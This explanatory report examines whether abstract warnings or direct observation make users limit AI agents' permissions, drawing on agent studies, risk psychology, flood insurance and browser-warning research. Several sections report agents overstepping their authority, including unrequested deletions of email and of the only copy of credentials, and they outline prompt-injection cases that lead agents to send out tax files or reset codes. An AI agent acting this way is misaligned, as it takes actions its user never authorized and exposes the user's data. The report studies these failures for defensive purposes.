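# How warnings and direct observation affect the access users give AI agents

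## AI agents, permissions and what might make users careful

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending email or editing files. Its permissions determine what it can technically read, change, send or spend. Users decide how much of their email, files and money an agent can reach, sometimes deliberately and sometimes by leaving the settings alone. One view is that general warnings hardly affect these decisions, and that people become careful only after they have watched an agent misuse its access. Researchers in risk psychology and computer security tested versions of this idea on older technology well before agents existed.

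The question now concerns ordinary consumers as well as programmers. Meta announced Muse, a personal agent with a free tier, in September 2026 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). In December, OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to more of its subscribers (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Companies use the word "agent" loosely in their marketing. Shome, Krishnan and Das, in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2026), look for software with at least some of these properties: the user delegates decisions to it, it acts on other systems as well as producing text, it works through several steps, and the user can supervise and correct it along the way.

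A user might connect an AI assistant to her email, calendar and files, then ask it to set up a meeting with her accountant and send him last year's tax return. The language model receives her request and a list of tools it can call. It outputs a tool call, perhaps a mailbox search for the accountant's address, and the surrounding software runs the search and returns the result. The model uses that result to select the next step, and the process repeats for the calendar, the tax folder and the outgoing message, without the user choosing any of the steps.

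Permissions take effect between the model's call and the tool. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a program placed there that can forward a call, hold it for the user or block it. An instruction typed into the conversation cannot stop a call in this way. Summer Yue of Meta had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email.

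### How users grant access

The user first grants access at setup. When she connects the assistant to a Gmail account, she sees a request for one or more "scopes", each a fixed set of permissions. Google's list for developers includes one scope that lets an app view messages and settings, and another that lets it manage drafts and send mail. A broader scope allows reading, writing and sending mail, but not permanently deleting it without going through the trash. The broadest scope allows that too. The accountant task needs only reading and sending. Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope that will do, so the company behind the agent chooses which scopes to request before the user responds.

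Standing rules set in advance how the agent may use its access. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels. ChatGPT can ask before everything, read freely but ask before making changes, carry out low-risk actions without asking, or carry out every supported action without asking. Muse users can also limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. If the user changes none of these settings, the agent works with its default permission.

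An approval prompt pauses the agent until the user allows or denies one action. In ChatGPT, the prompt is a card that describes the app and the proposed action, such as sending a message with a tax return attached. Some cards also offer "Always allow", which turns approval given during one task into a standing rule for later ones.

In automatic review, a model checks each of the agent's actions in the user's place and allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user. This became the default for new sessions on most plans of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, on 14 August 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Companies adopt automatic review partly because approval prompts wear people out. Meta executives told Axios that users who must approve every small action may start to approve reflexively. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of prompts, according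 to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Users cannot always tell which arrangement they have. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each Gmail permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the action as requiring no approval. They reproduced this at least three times. A user who chose that setting to decide for herself would have been relying, at least sometimes, on a model's judgement.

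Part of the difficulty is that designers took these arrangements from older software. A phone app's needs are predictable, so its user can decide on access at installation or answer an occasional question about location or the camera. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), argue that both methods suit agents badly. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so its user may not know at installation what access it will need, and it may take too many steps for questions during use to work.

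The assistant also needs access to be useful. With access only to the calendar, it can suggest a meeting on Tuesday at three, but it needs to send email to invite the accountant and open files to attach the tax return. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, says in Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* that users have to "get more and more comfortable with giving it access to more" for Muse to be as helpful as it can be.

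The same permissions determine how much damage the assistant can do, and two together can allow more damage than either would alone. To leak a tax return, an assistant would generally need both access to the file and a way to send it out. The assistant in the example has both. It may also work while its user is away. OpenAI lets eligible users create tasks that start when a new message arrives in a connected Gmail account, so the agent may handle mail that its user has not yet read.

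Wide permissions are a poor measure of carelessness. A user who understands the risk and decides the saved hours are worth it can have the same settings as one who clicked through the setup screen without reading it.

### Mistakes, overreach and prompt injection

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to send a tax return to their accountant, but the address book holds two people with the accountant's surname and the agent picks the wrong one. This is an honest mistake, because the agent was doing what the user asked and got a fact wrong. Anthropic gives examples from programming, such as an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy and misjudges how many people its action will affect.

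Overreach is an action the agent was able to take but the user's task did not call for. For example, an assistant sends a tax return to the right accountant, then deletes a batch of old tax emails because they look like clutter. It has technical permission to delete them, but not the user's authorization. Yan distinguishes this action overreach from data overreach, in which the agent reads something the task did not require, such as bank activity when helping with a travel budget.

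An agent can overreach without harming the user. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, open with an invented user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes a few messages. The deleted messages are promotions, so Emily loses nothing of value, but the agent made a decision she had kept for herself. The outcome was worse when Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, casually asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, and one was the only copy of the passwords and keys for a working system. Three of the four agents deleted that copy.

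Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of AI agents going beyond their instructions, built 286 test tasks from them and ran each task with several models and agent programs. In 19.2% of 6,864 runs, the agent took an action the user had not authorized. On matched tasks, the rate was similar whether the action did direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%), which suggests that a user who looks only for damage will miss much of the overreach. These figures do not estimate how often overreach happens in daily use, because the tasks reproduce situations in which agents had already gone too far.

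Users contribute to the problem by not stating limits. Few people spell out what an agent may do when they ask it to tidy a folder. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of tasks that were identical except for a passage stating what the user had agreed to. The agent exceeded those limits 17.1% of the time without the passage and never with it.

Prompt injection requires an attacker, who hides instructions in content the agent reads to make the agent act against its user's wishes. In a hypothetical case from OpenAI, a malicious email tricks an agent into forwarding sensitive tax documents to the attacker's address. The assistant in the example could come across that email while it searches the mailbox for the accountant. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product the company has since withdrawn, describes another case in which an agent checks the user's calendar and email to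 choose a restaurant, comes across a malicious comment on the web, and follows its instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile site. An agent can be exposed to this kind of attack just by reading, so "read-only" access is less harmless than it sounds.

The remedies differ too. A prompt before every deletion would save the old tax emails, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending a return to a stranger. For injection, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* recommends limiting the agent to the data a task needs and avoiding broad orders, such as telling it to review the mailbox and do whatever is necessary. Agents can also exceed their instructions without an attacker. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, they did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injection (17.6%). A user who has watched an agent delete too much has learned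 something about deletion, but she may not then think about hidden instructions in her email.

### Three claims about warnings and experience

An abstract warning is a general statement that harm is possible, tied neither to the user's own data nor to a particular action. OpenAI provides a typical one when it says that letting ChatGPT perform all actions "carries elevated risk". Direct observation means seeing an agent or program misuse access oneself, in real use or in a simulation. The popular view that warnings fail where observation succeeds contains three claims:

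1. Abstract warnings change little.
2. Seeing misuse changes attitudes.
3. Seeing misuse changes the permissions people set, and the change lasts.

Each of these claims could be true while the others are false. Users who ignore a general warning about elevated risk might also be unmoved by a frightening experience, because the assistant is too useful to restrict. They might still respond to a specific warning, such as a notice that the agent is about to send a tax return to an unfamiliar address. A user whose tax return is leaked may trust the assistant less but leave every setting unchanged because she has no other way to get through her email. Or she may cut off its access that evening and restore it within a month, so showing a lasting change requires checking the settings again later.

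Even a direct comparison between a warning and an observed incident can mislead, because the two differ in several ways. The incident involves a particular action, may involve the user's own data, and may have harmed the user. If people react more strongly to the incident, any of these differences could be the reason.

Second-hand observation, meaning news of a specific incident that happened to somebody else, helps to distinguish abstract warnings from direct observation. A person who reads about Yue's inbox learns how a particular agent failed, but none of the reader's own messages were at stake. This is more concrete than an abstract warning and less personal than direct observation, so its effects cannot be assumed to match those of either.

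How people came to see the misuse also affects what a comparison can show. People whose own agents misbehaved in real use may have granted more access than others to begin with, or given the agent riskier work, so simply comparing them with everyone else would mix those differences with the effect of the incident. Researchers can avoid this by showing a simulated incident to people chosen at random, but participants may then know that no real account is in danger.

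### Four outcomes

Studies of carefulness measure different outcomes under similar names. The least demanding is noticing a risk, meaning the user can say when asked that the assistant might send her tax return to the wrong person. The next is saying that she will be careful, usually on a questionnaire. A third is changing a setting, which researchers can often check without relying on what users report. The last is avoiding harm, which in this example means the tax return doesn't go to the wrong person.

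Switching to a stricter setting does not necessarily prevent harm, and sometimes it protects the user less than she thinks. In ChatGPT, changing an app's permission does not revoke access already granted to the account; the user has to disconnect the account to stop future access through it. Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it, and that old sessions kept the access if the user reopened them. If a rule tells the agent always to ask, the user's protection depends on how she answers.

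An experiment by Yan measured several of these outcomes separately. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach. Yan recorded the standing rules that one group of participants set, how much control participants felt they had, and what share of the overreach they or the system blocked. Yan also reports the share of required actions that went ahead, since an assistant that did nothing would avoid all overreach but be useless.

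Avoided harm is much harder to observe outside a simulation. If a user's assistant leaks nothing for a month, she may have chosen its permissions well, or she may have received no malicious email and had no contacts the assistant could confuse, such as two accountants with the same surname.

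## Learning about a rare risk from descriptions and from experience

A user whose AI assistant has gone a month without leaking anything has some evidence that it is safe, though less than she may think. She could also learn about the risk from a description, such as a statement of how often agents send files to the wrong person. Psychologists have used gambles to compare these two ways of learning, because the experimenter knows a gamble's true odds. People treat a rare event differently when they are told its odds than when they learn them from experience. This is called the description-experience gap.

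### Six pairs of gambles

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students at the Technion in Israel to choose between pairs of options. Half of the students read the payoffs and odds on a screen. The other half saw a button for each option and could click it to draw a random outcome from that option. They could make as many free practice draws as they liked before choosing an option to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six pairs, so every percentage below comes from 25 people. Amounts are in points worth two cents each, and a gamble paid zero if it did not produce the stated outcome.

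| Option with the higher average payoff | Other option | Chose the higher average after reading the odds | Chose the higher average after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
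| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 most resembles a decision about permissions. The sure loss is like the small, regular effort of checking what an agent does, and the gamble is like leaving it unchecked and occasionally suffering a large loss. Most students who read the odds accepted the sure loss, while most who sampled took the gamble. In all six pairs, the two groups differed in the direction expected if people give a rare outcome too much weight when they read about it and too little when they sample. The difference was statistically significant in every pair except the choice between a 20% chance of winning 4 points and a 25% chance of winning 3.

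The description made people more careful about a rare loss, which looks like the reverse of the popular view. But the students read exact odds and amounts, while a user who reads that a setting "carries elevated risk" gets neither. Also, 12 of the 25 students who sampled that pair saw the 32-point loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, 6 gambled (46%), which is not far from the 36% of students who gambled after reading the odds. The samples are tiny, but seeing the loss seems to have made people about as careful as a good description did.

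The students saw too little because they stopped early, after a median of 15 draws per pair across both options. In the pair with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32. Recent draws also seemed to count for more. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

Researchers have disputed how much of the gap comes from small samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, recount Fox and Hadar's suggestion that sampling error explains the gap. If so, people may weigh what they saw sensibly but have seen too few rare events.

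Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap between choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience averaged 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when people chose between a risky and a safe option, but nearly disappeared on the same measure when both options were risky. The largest cause the researchers found was reliance on small samples. In 36% of trials where people decided when to stop sampling, they had never seen at least one of the possible outcomes.

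Small samples do not explain the whole gap. When Wulff and colleagues looked only at trials in which the frequencies people saw happened to fall within 10% of the true odds, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. Experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error still found an average gap of 14.8 points, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. These experiments used different gambles and methods, so subtracting their average from the overall figure would not give the share due to small samples.

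An agent's user also faces a more complicated situation than these participants did. Olschewski et al. (2023), in *The Future of Decisions From Experience*, note that researchers mostly use a simplified task in which people repeatedly choose between two options and see numbers as feedback. An agent's user gets no score after each task and may not notice when something has gone wrong.

### One misuse in 500 tasks

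Hertwig and colleagues counted an event as rare if its probability was 20% or less. Misuse by an agent could be much rarer than that. Suppose an agent misuses its access in 1 task in 500, each task is independent of the others, and the user notices every misuse. The chance that a single task goes well is 0.998, so the chance of seeing no misuse in 100 tasks is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. To find how many tasks give her an even chance of seeing at least one, we solve 0.998ⁿ = 0.5:

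n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.998 ≈ 346

At five tasks a day, that is about ten weeks.

If 1,000 people each give this agent 100 tasks, about 819 will see no misuse, 164 will see one case and 17 will see more. None of them can arrive at the true rate from experience alone, because most will observe a rate of zero and those who see one case will observe five times the true rate.

Making the agent safer makes it harder for users to learn about the risk from experience. If the agent misuses access in 1 task in 5,000, about 98% of users will see no misuse in 100 tasks. A user would need about 3,465 tasks, or nearly two years at five a day, to have an even chance of seeing one. A run of 100 uneventful tasks is only about 1.2 times as likely with this agent as with one that misuses access in 1 task in 500, so it hardly helps a user tell them apart. A single incident may still do just as much damage, or more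 if the user has widened the agent's permissions in the meantime. Staging an incident would let users see a misuse without waiting for a real one, and some employers already do this with simulated phishing emails.

The 1-in-500 rate is only an illustration, and the real rate will depend heavily on the task. Misuse may also cluster, for instance if an agent keeps confusing the same two contacts in one user's address book. If users notice only half of all misuse, the figure of 346 tasks rises to 693.

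### Warnings that come after safe experience

Given these numbers, many warnings will probably reach users who have already had a long run of good results. *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) tested whether such a run changes a warning's effect. Participants made 100 choices between two buttons. One always paid 10 cents, and the other paid 13 cents but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15 instead. The risky button still paid more on average, about 11.5 cents. Before starting, some participants read a warning that gave the odds and size of the loss. The rest read it after 50 choices, with a note that it had been true from the beginning.

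In one of the five studies, participants saw what both buttons paid after every choice, so everyone had the same information by the halfway point. Over the remaining 50 choices, people warned late pressed the risky button 80% of the time, compared with 53% for those warned at the start. The order of the evidence would not have affected an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The researchers excluded the few people who saw the $15 loss, which could have skewed the comparison because risk-takers were more likely to see it. They therefore ran another version in which any loss appeared only at the end, so nobody had to be excluded. In that version, the rates were 71% for people warned late and 46% for those warned at the start.

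Habit explains part of the effect, because people tended to repeat their recent choices. But the researchers estimated that differences in people's choices before the halfway point accounted for only 10% to 30% of it. Most of the effect came from a lasting difference in how willing the two groups were to take the risk.

An early warning helped only when people were also making decisions. When participants only watched outcomes for the first 50 rounds, the timing of the warning made no significant difference, and even those warned at the start later chose the risky button 77% of the time. In a final study, 50 people read a full description of both buttons, and when they had to pick one for all 100 plays, only 28% picked the risky one. This suggests that the early warning brought people's choices closer to what they would want if fully informed, and that a run of 13-cent payments moved their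 choices further from it.

Barron and colleagues also cite a 1995 case in which the US drug regulator ordered a strong warning on cisapride, a drug for stomach complaints. Use then fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. Barron and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, since the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, repeat users may have had good reason to think the drug was helping them.

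Similarly, Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* reports that one of the most consistent findings in research on product warnings is that people who are more familiar with a product are less likely to notice, read, recall or follow its warnings. Habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a warning because they have seen it so often, is a different problem and would not apply to Barron's participants, who saw their warning once.

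A warning about an agent probably works best when the user first decides what the agent may access. Ten weeks later, the user would weigh the same warning against several hundred tasks that went well. The experiment supports this only for warnings that state a specific loss and its odds, and no company can yet tell users the odds that its agent will, for example, leak a tax return.

### Near misses and avoidance

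Even when an agent makes a mistake, the user may draw the wrong lesson. Suppose the assistant sends the tax return to the wrong accountant, but the message bounces because the address is out of date. This is a near miss, an event that could well have ended badly but by chance did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers and organizations count near misses as successes and so feel safer, although the statistical risk hasn't changed. In one of their experiments, participants ran the daily operations of a simulated vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. Everyone read the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses, so the researchers could separate the effect of the near misses from that of the failure rate.

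Later work with Matthew Cronin supports their argument. Its abstract, quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, reports that people who interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions. Newswise describes similar results for hurricanes and flooding, with both professional risk experts and the public taking fewer precautions after experiencing a near miss.

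It is less clear how general this is. The workplace-safety article *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, describes the research as "unequivocal" in showing that near misses reassure people much more often than they alarm them. But Dillon, in *Close encounters*, says that some kinds of close call can make people more likely to prepare. She mentions a study that found no evidence that the false alarm over Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996, made residents ignore Hurricane Fran shortly afterward. Emily, the invented user whose agent deleted only promotional emails, could likewise decide either that the agent's mistakes are harmless or that it deletes things without asking.

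Actual harm can lead to the opposite error. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) propose a "hot stove effect" as an alternative to explaining caution by people's traits or culture. Denrell explains the mechanism in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. People who overrate something keep using it and eventually find out, but people who underrate it avoid it and never do.

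If an agent misuses its access in 1 of every 500 tasks, a user who sees this happen on her fifth task has observed a rate 100 times too high. If she disconnects the agent for good, she will never see the hundreds of uneventful tasks that would bring the observed rate closer to the true one. Disconnecting it may still be the right decision if another incident would harm her more than the agent helps her. But her continued avoidance does not show that she has judged the risk well. The hot stove effect is a theoretical account of learning, and we cannot infer from it how many users would respond this way.

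### How long caution lasts after a flood

Researchers need to follow people's behaviour for years to find out whether a bad experience has a lasting effect. They can do this with US flood insurance because homeowners decide every year whether to buy it. The federal government does not raise a homeowner's rate because of a flood, so if more people buy insurance after one, a change in price is unlikely to be the reason.

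In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) used data from 1990 to 2007 to compare the number of flood insurance policies per person in flooded communities with the number in the year before the flood. The number was 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher the year after, a modest increase even at its peak. It then declined steadily, and after nine years there was no detectable effect. Flood maps and decades of records were already available before the flood, and one more flood added little to that information.

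Gallagher also looked at communities that had stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one. Policies there rose by about a third as much, and the effect lasted six years. This is some of the clearest evidence that second-hand observation changes behaviour, though less than direct observation does. The comparison is imperfect because many homeowners in a "flooded" community would have had no water in their own homes.

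The decline has at least two possible explanations. Residents may forget the flood, or those who remember it may move away and newcomers replace them. Gallagher's data track policies by community rather than by household, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. Insurance fell back faster in growing communities, which fits the newcomer explanation, but it did not jump more after a flood in counties with high migration. Other evidence suggests that the effect fades within individuals. Barron and colleagues cite a 1989 review by Weinstein, which found that accidents have a surprisingly short-lived effect on victims' behaviour, such as seatbelt use.

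Caution about agents might last longer than caution about floods, because a strict permission generally stays in place until the user changes it, whereas a flood insurance policy ends if the homeowner does nothing. But an agent with little access may keep interrupting the user with approval prompts, and a prompt with an "Always allow" button lets her easily undo the restriction.

### Why seeing an incident might matter more

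Psychologists have several explanations for why people might give more weight to an event they have seen than to one they have only read about. One is availability, which means that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Another is the affect heuristic, in which people judge a risk by how they feel about it. PreventionWeb's *Do I stay or do I go?* describes how people judge the danger of hurricanes partly from facts and partly from emotion. A third is psychological distance. People think less concretely about events that are distant, improbable or likely to happen to someone else, and so give them less weight. If an agent leaked a user's own tax return last week, the incident is easy to recall, upsetting and close to her, so all three explanations predict that she will be more careful.

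Gallagher's results are some evidence about which explanation is right. Within a television market, the rise in insurance did not depend on a community's distance from the flood. That fits availability, since everyone could have seen the same news, and counts against an explanation based on distance. Expensive floods had no more effect than cheaper ones, which is some evidence against the affect heuristic if expensive floods are more frightening. However, Gallagher concludes that the overall pattern fits both availability and ordinary learning in which people forget or never knew about older floods.

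A study of advertising offers better support for psychological distance. Public Citizen reports that people who saw an advertisement with a side-effect warning were at first less likely to buy the product than those who saw one without it. But when delivery was three months away, or two weeks had passed since the advertisement, those who had seen the warning bought more. Distance may have made the side effects matter less to buyers and the seller's apparent honesty matter more. This would explain the reversal better than forgetting does, because forgetting the warning should only have removed its effect.

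An experiment with agents could separate these explanations more directly. Researchers could randomly assign users to see the same misuse in their own account or a stranger's, with or without harm. A month later, they could remind half the users of the incident and then check everyone's permissions. If availability is responsible, the reminder should restore lost caution, and a stranger's incident should reduce permissions as much as the user's own if users remember both equally well. If the affect heuristic is responsible, a harmful incident should reduce permissions more than an equally memorable harmless one, and users should also come to think the agent is less useful. If distance itself matters, an incident in the user's own account should reduce permissions more than a stranger's, even when memory and fear are equal. Researchers would have to measure both memory and fear, because an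 incident in the user's own account would probably be easier to remember and more frightening.

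## Web browser security warnings

Browser makers can record how people respond to millions of warnings during ordinary browsing, when their own accounts may be at risk. We can learn more about everyday behavior from these records than from gambles for a few cents. However, a browser warning appears when the user is about to open a particular website, and it blocks the page until she decides whether to continue. It works much like an approval prompt, so findings about it apply more readily to such prompts than to an abstract warning given at setup.

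Most of the research concerns two kinds of warning. A certificate warning (an "SSL warning" in older papers) appears when the browser cannot confirm that it has a private connection to the right website. Sites prove their identity with a digital certificate from an organization the browser trusts. The check fails when an attacker intercepts the connection, or when the site's owner sets up the server badly or lets the certificate expire, and the browser usually cannot tell which has happened. A malware or phishing warning appears when the site is on a list of sites that infect computers or trick visitors. Chrome and Firefox both used a list from Google with very few mistakes.

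### Early laboratory studies

Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, asked 409 people online about the certificate warnings in three browsers. Fewer than half said they would continue to the site. The researchers then had 100 people look up information in a laboratory, where certificate warnings appeared during the tasks. When the site belonged to the participant's bank, 90% clicked through the warning in Firefox 2, 90% in Internet Explorer 7 and 55% in Firefox 3. For a university library's site, the figures were 95%, 100% and 60%. People clicked through far more often than the survey suggested, and the type of site made little difference. Some participants found Firefox 3's warning too complicated to get past and asked to switch browsers, so its lower rate may partly reflect confusion.

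Being in a laboratory may have made people less careful. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a replication in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another experiment, 57 people saw a certificate warning while logging into a bank's website, and 53% clicked through. Among those using their own passwords rather than made-up ones, 36% did.

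### Warnings in ordinary use

To see what people do outside the laboratory, Akhawe and Felt used data from people who had agreed to share usage statistics with Google or with Mozilla, which makes Firefox. They counted 25.4 million warnings, nearly all from May and June 2013, and calculated how often users clicked through them.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
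| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Some browser security warnings stop most users. Chrome users heeded more than three quarters of malware warnings but clicked through 70% of certificate warnings. Accuracy is a likely reason for the difference, since nearly every malware warning was correct, while certificate warnings often resulted from misconfigured servers rather than attacks. But the two kinds of warning also looked different and described different threats, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of accuracy.

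A user who clicks through a warning may have judged the risk correctly, for example when a favourite site's certificate has just expired. Akhawe and Felt could not tell which certificate warnings were false alarms, so we don't know how many of the 70% put anyone in danger.

Part of the gap between the two browsers comes from differences in which warnings were counted. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one site with a certificate error but visits another nine times. In Firefox, she clicks through one warning out of two (50%). In Chrome, she clicks through nine out of ten (90%), though she has made the same choices. Chrome's figures also left out certificate warnings that users could not bypass, which appeared on some important sites, such as PayPal. This omission could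 explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

Extra clicks seem to have mattered less. Getting past a certificate warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome, but about 85% of the people who reached Firefox's last step continued. Chrome users got past malware warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though it took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision and then click as many times as they need to.

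Some users were evidently paying attention, because Chrome users clicked through 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates but 81.8% of warnings about certificates from an unknown issuer. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, so designers cannot count on a link to convey anything important.

The most technical users were not always the most careful. Users of Chrome's most experimental version, which Google intends for enthusiasts and developers, clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings. The pattern did not hold for every warning, but it is a reason to doubt that early adopters of AI agents will be especially cautious.

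### A new design for Chrome

Google then tested whether a different warning design would change how Chrome users responded. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* reports on a trial of six certificate warnings, which users saw 130,754 times. When Chrome showed a version of Firefox's warning, the share of warnings that users obeyed rose from about 30% to 44%.

In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) designed a new warning that they wanted users to understand or, failing that, to obey. The old text described a certificate that the computer's operating system did not trust. The new text had the heading "Your connection is not private" and warned that attackers might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. It required roughly a sixth-grade reading level, compared with an eleventh-grade level for the old text.

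Felt and colleagues tested the new text, Chrome's old text and the text from three other browsers in short online surveys, which drew 7,537 responses. One question asked whether a user who ignored the warning while checking email might get malware or might have their email read by a hacker. The correct answer is that a hacker might read the email, and 49.2% of people who saw the new text chose it, compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text. Guessing would have produced 50%. Another question asked what a hacker might see if the user ignored a warning on Bank of America's website. Only 18% of people chose bank statements, both among those who read the old text and among those who read the new one. Most thought everything listed was at risk, including documents on their own computers.

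The new design also had a bright blue button that led back to safety, while the link to continue was plain grey text that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". In a month-long experiment in 2014, the researchers randomly assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to different warnings. Each warning appeared more than 4,000 times.

| Text | Design | Share of warnings obeyed |
|---|---|---|
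| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the design. After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of warnings that users obeyed rose from 37% to 62%. The share was still 61% several months later, so novelty is unlikely to be the main reason for the rise. Most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, so they had little chance to tire of them.

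People therefore became more cautious without understanding the threat much better. Some of that caution was probably an unnecessary response to false alarms, which Felt and colleagues could not distinguish from real attacks either. The same techniques could also make people less careful. For example, a company that wanted users to give its agent more access could put "Always allow" on the bright blue button.

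Google (2025) announced that Chrome would ask users before they first opened any public site without an encrypted connection, beginning with the version due in October 2026. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and Google reports that 95% of users saw fewer than three. According to Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025), Chrome tries a secure connection first and warns only about sites that the user has never or rarely visited. By default, it does not warn about private sites such as company intranets, which Google says reduces protection only slightly for people who seldom use them. The trial figures do not measure how many people heeded the warnings.

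### Habituation

Habituation gives designers good reason to keep warnings rare. Researchers used to infer habituation from people's choices, but brain scans measure it more directly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning, then fell further. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance.

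In an earlier brain-scanning study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that brain activity also declined for pictures of ordinary software, though less than for security warnings. They conclude that habituation is a natural result of how the brain works, not a sign of laziness. But a weaker brain response does not necessarily lead to a worse decision, since people may need less effort to recognize something familiar.

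In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured attention and behaviour over longer periods. They first scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements as they looked at 260 images a day, most of them security warnings. Attention fell during each session and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined over the week. It fell more slowly for warnings that varied, for example by turning red, adding a symbol or jiggling.

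The second experiment tested what people did on their own phones. For 15 weekdays, 102 students downloaded and rated three apps a day from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told participants to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. Participants had to pass a quiz on this rule, and those who reviewed too many forbidden apps risked losing course credit.

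Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, people whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance rejected 76%. Rejection rates fell even though participants saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Participants who installed a risky app suffered no harm and may have learned from this that the warnings did not matter, much as people in Barron's experiments learned from a run of safe choices. But neither group suffered harm, so this cannot easily explain the 21-point difference between them. Changing the warning's appearance seems to have prevented about two thirds of the decline. The remaining 11 points could reflect participants learning that the warnings did not matter, boredom with the study, or habituation that the changes did not prevent.

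Varying the appearance of approval prompts may also help. A coding agent can show many of them in one session, and they often look alike even when the actions they describe are very different. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its contents changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately.

### When ignoring a warning is rational

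A user may read a warning, understand it and still have good reason to ignore it. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Everyone who follows the advice spends time on it, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. If a precaution reduces the yearly chance of harm by Δp, and the harm costs H, then it is worth taking only if

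cost of the precaution < Δp × H

Herley applies this to phishing. He uses an estimate that phishing catches 0.37% of users a year and supposes that each victim spends 10 hours dealing with the consequences. That averages about 2.2 minutes per user per year (0.0037 × 600 minutes). Checking web addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. The comparison counts only time, but Herley notes that US banks generally refunded victims' losses.

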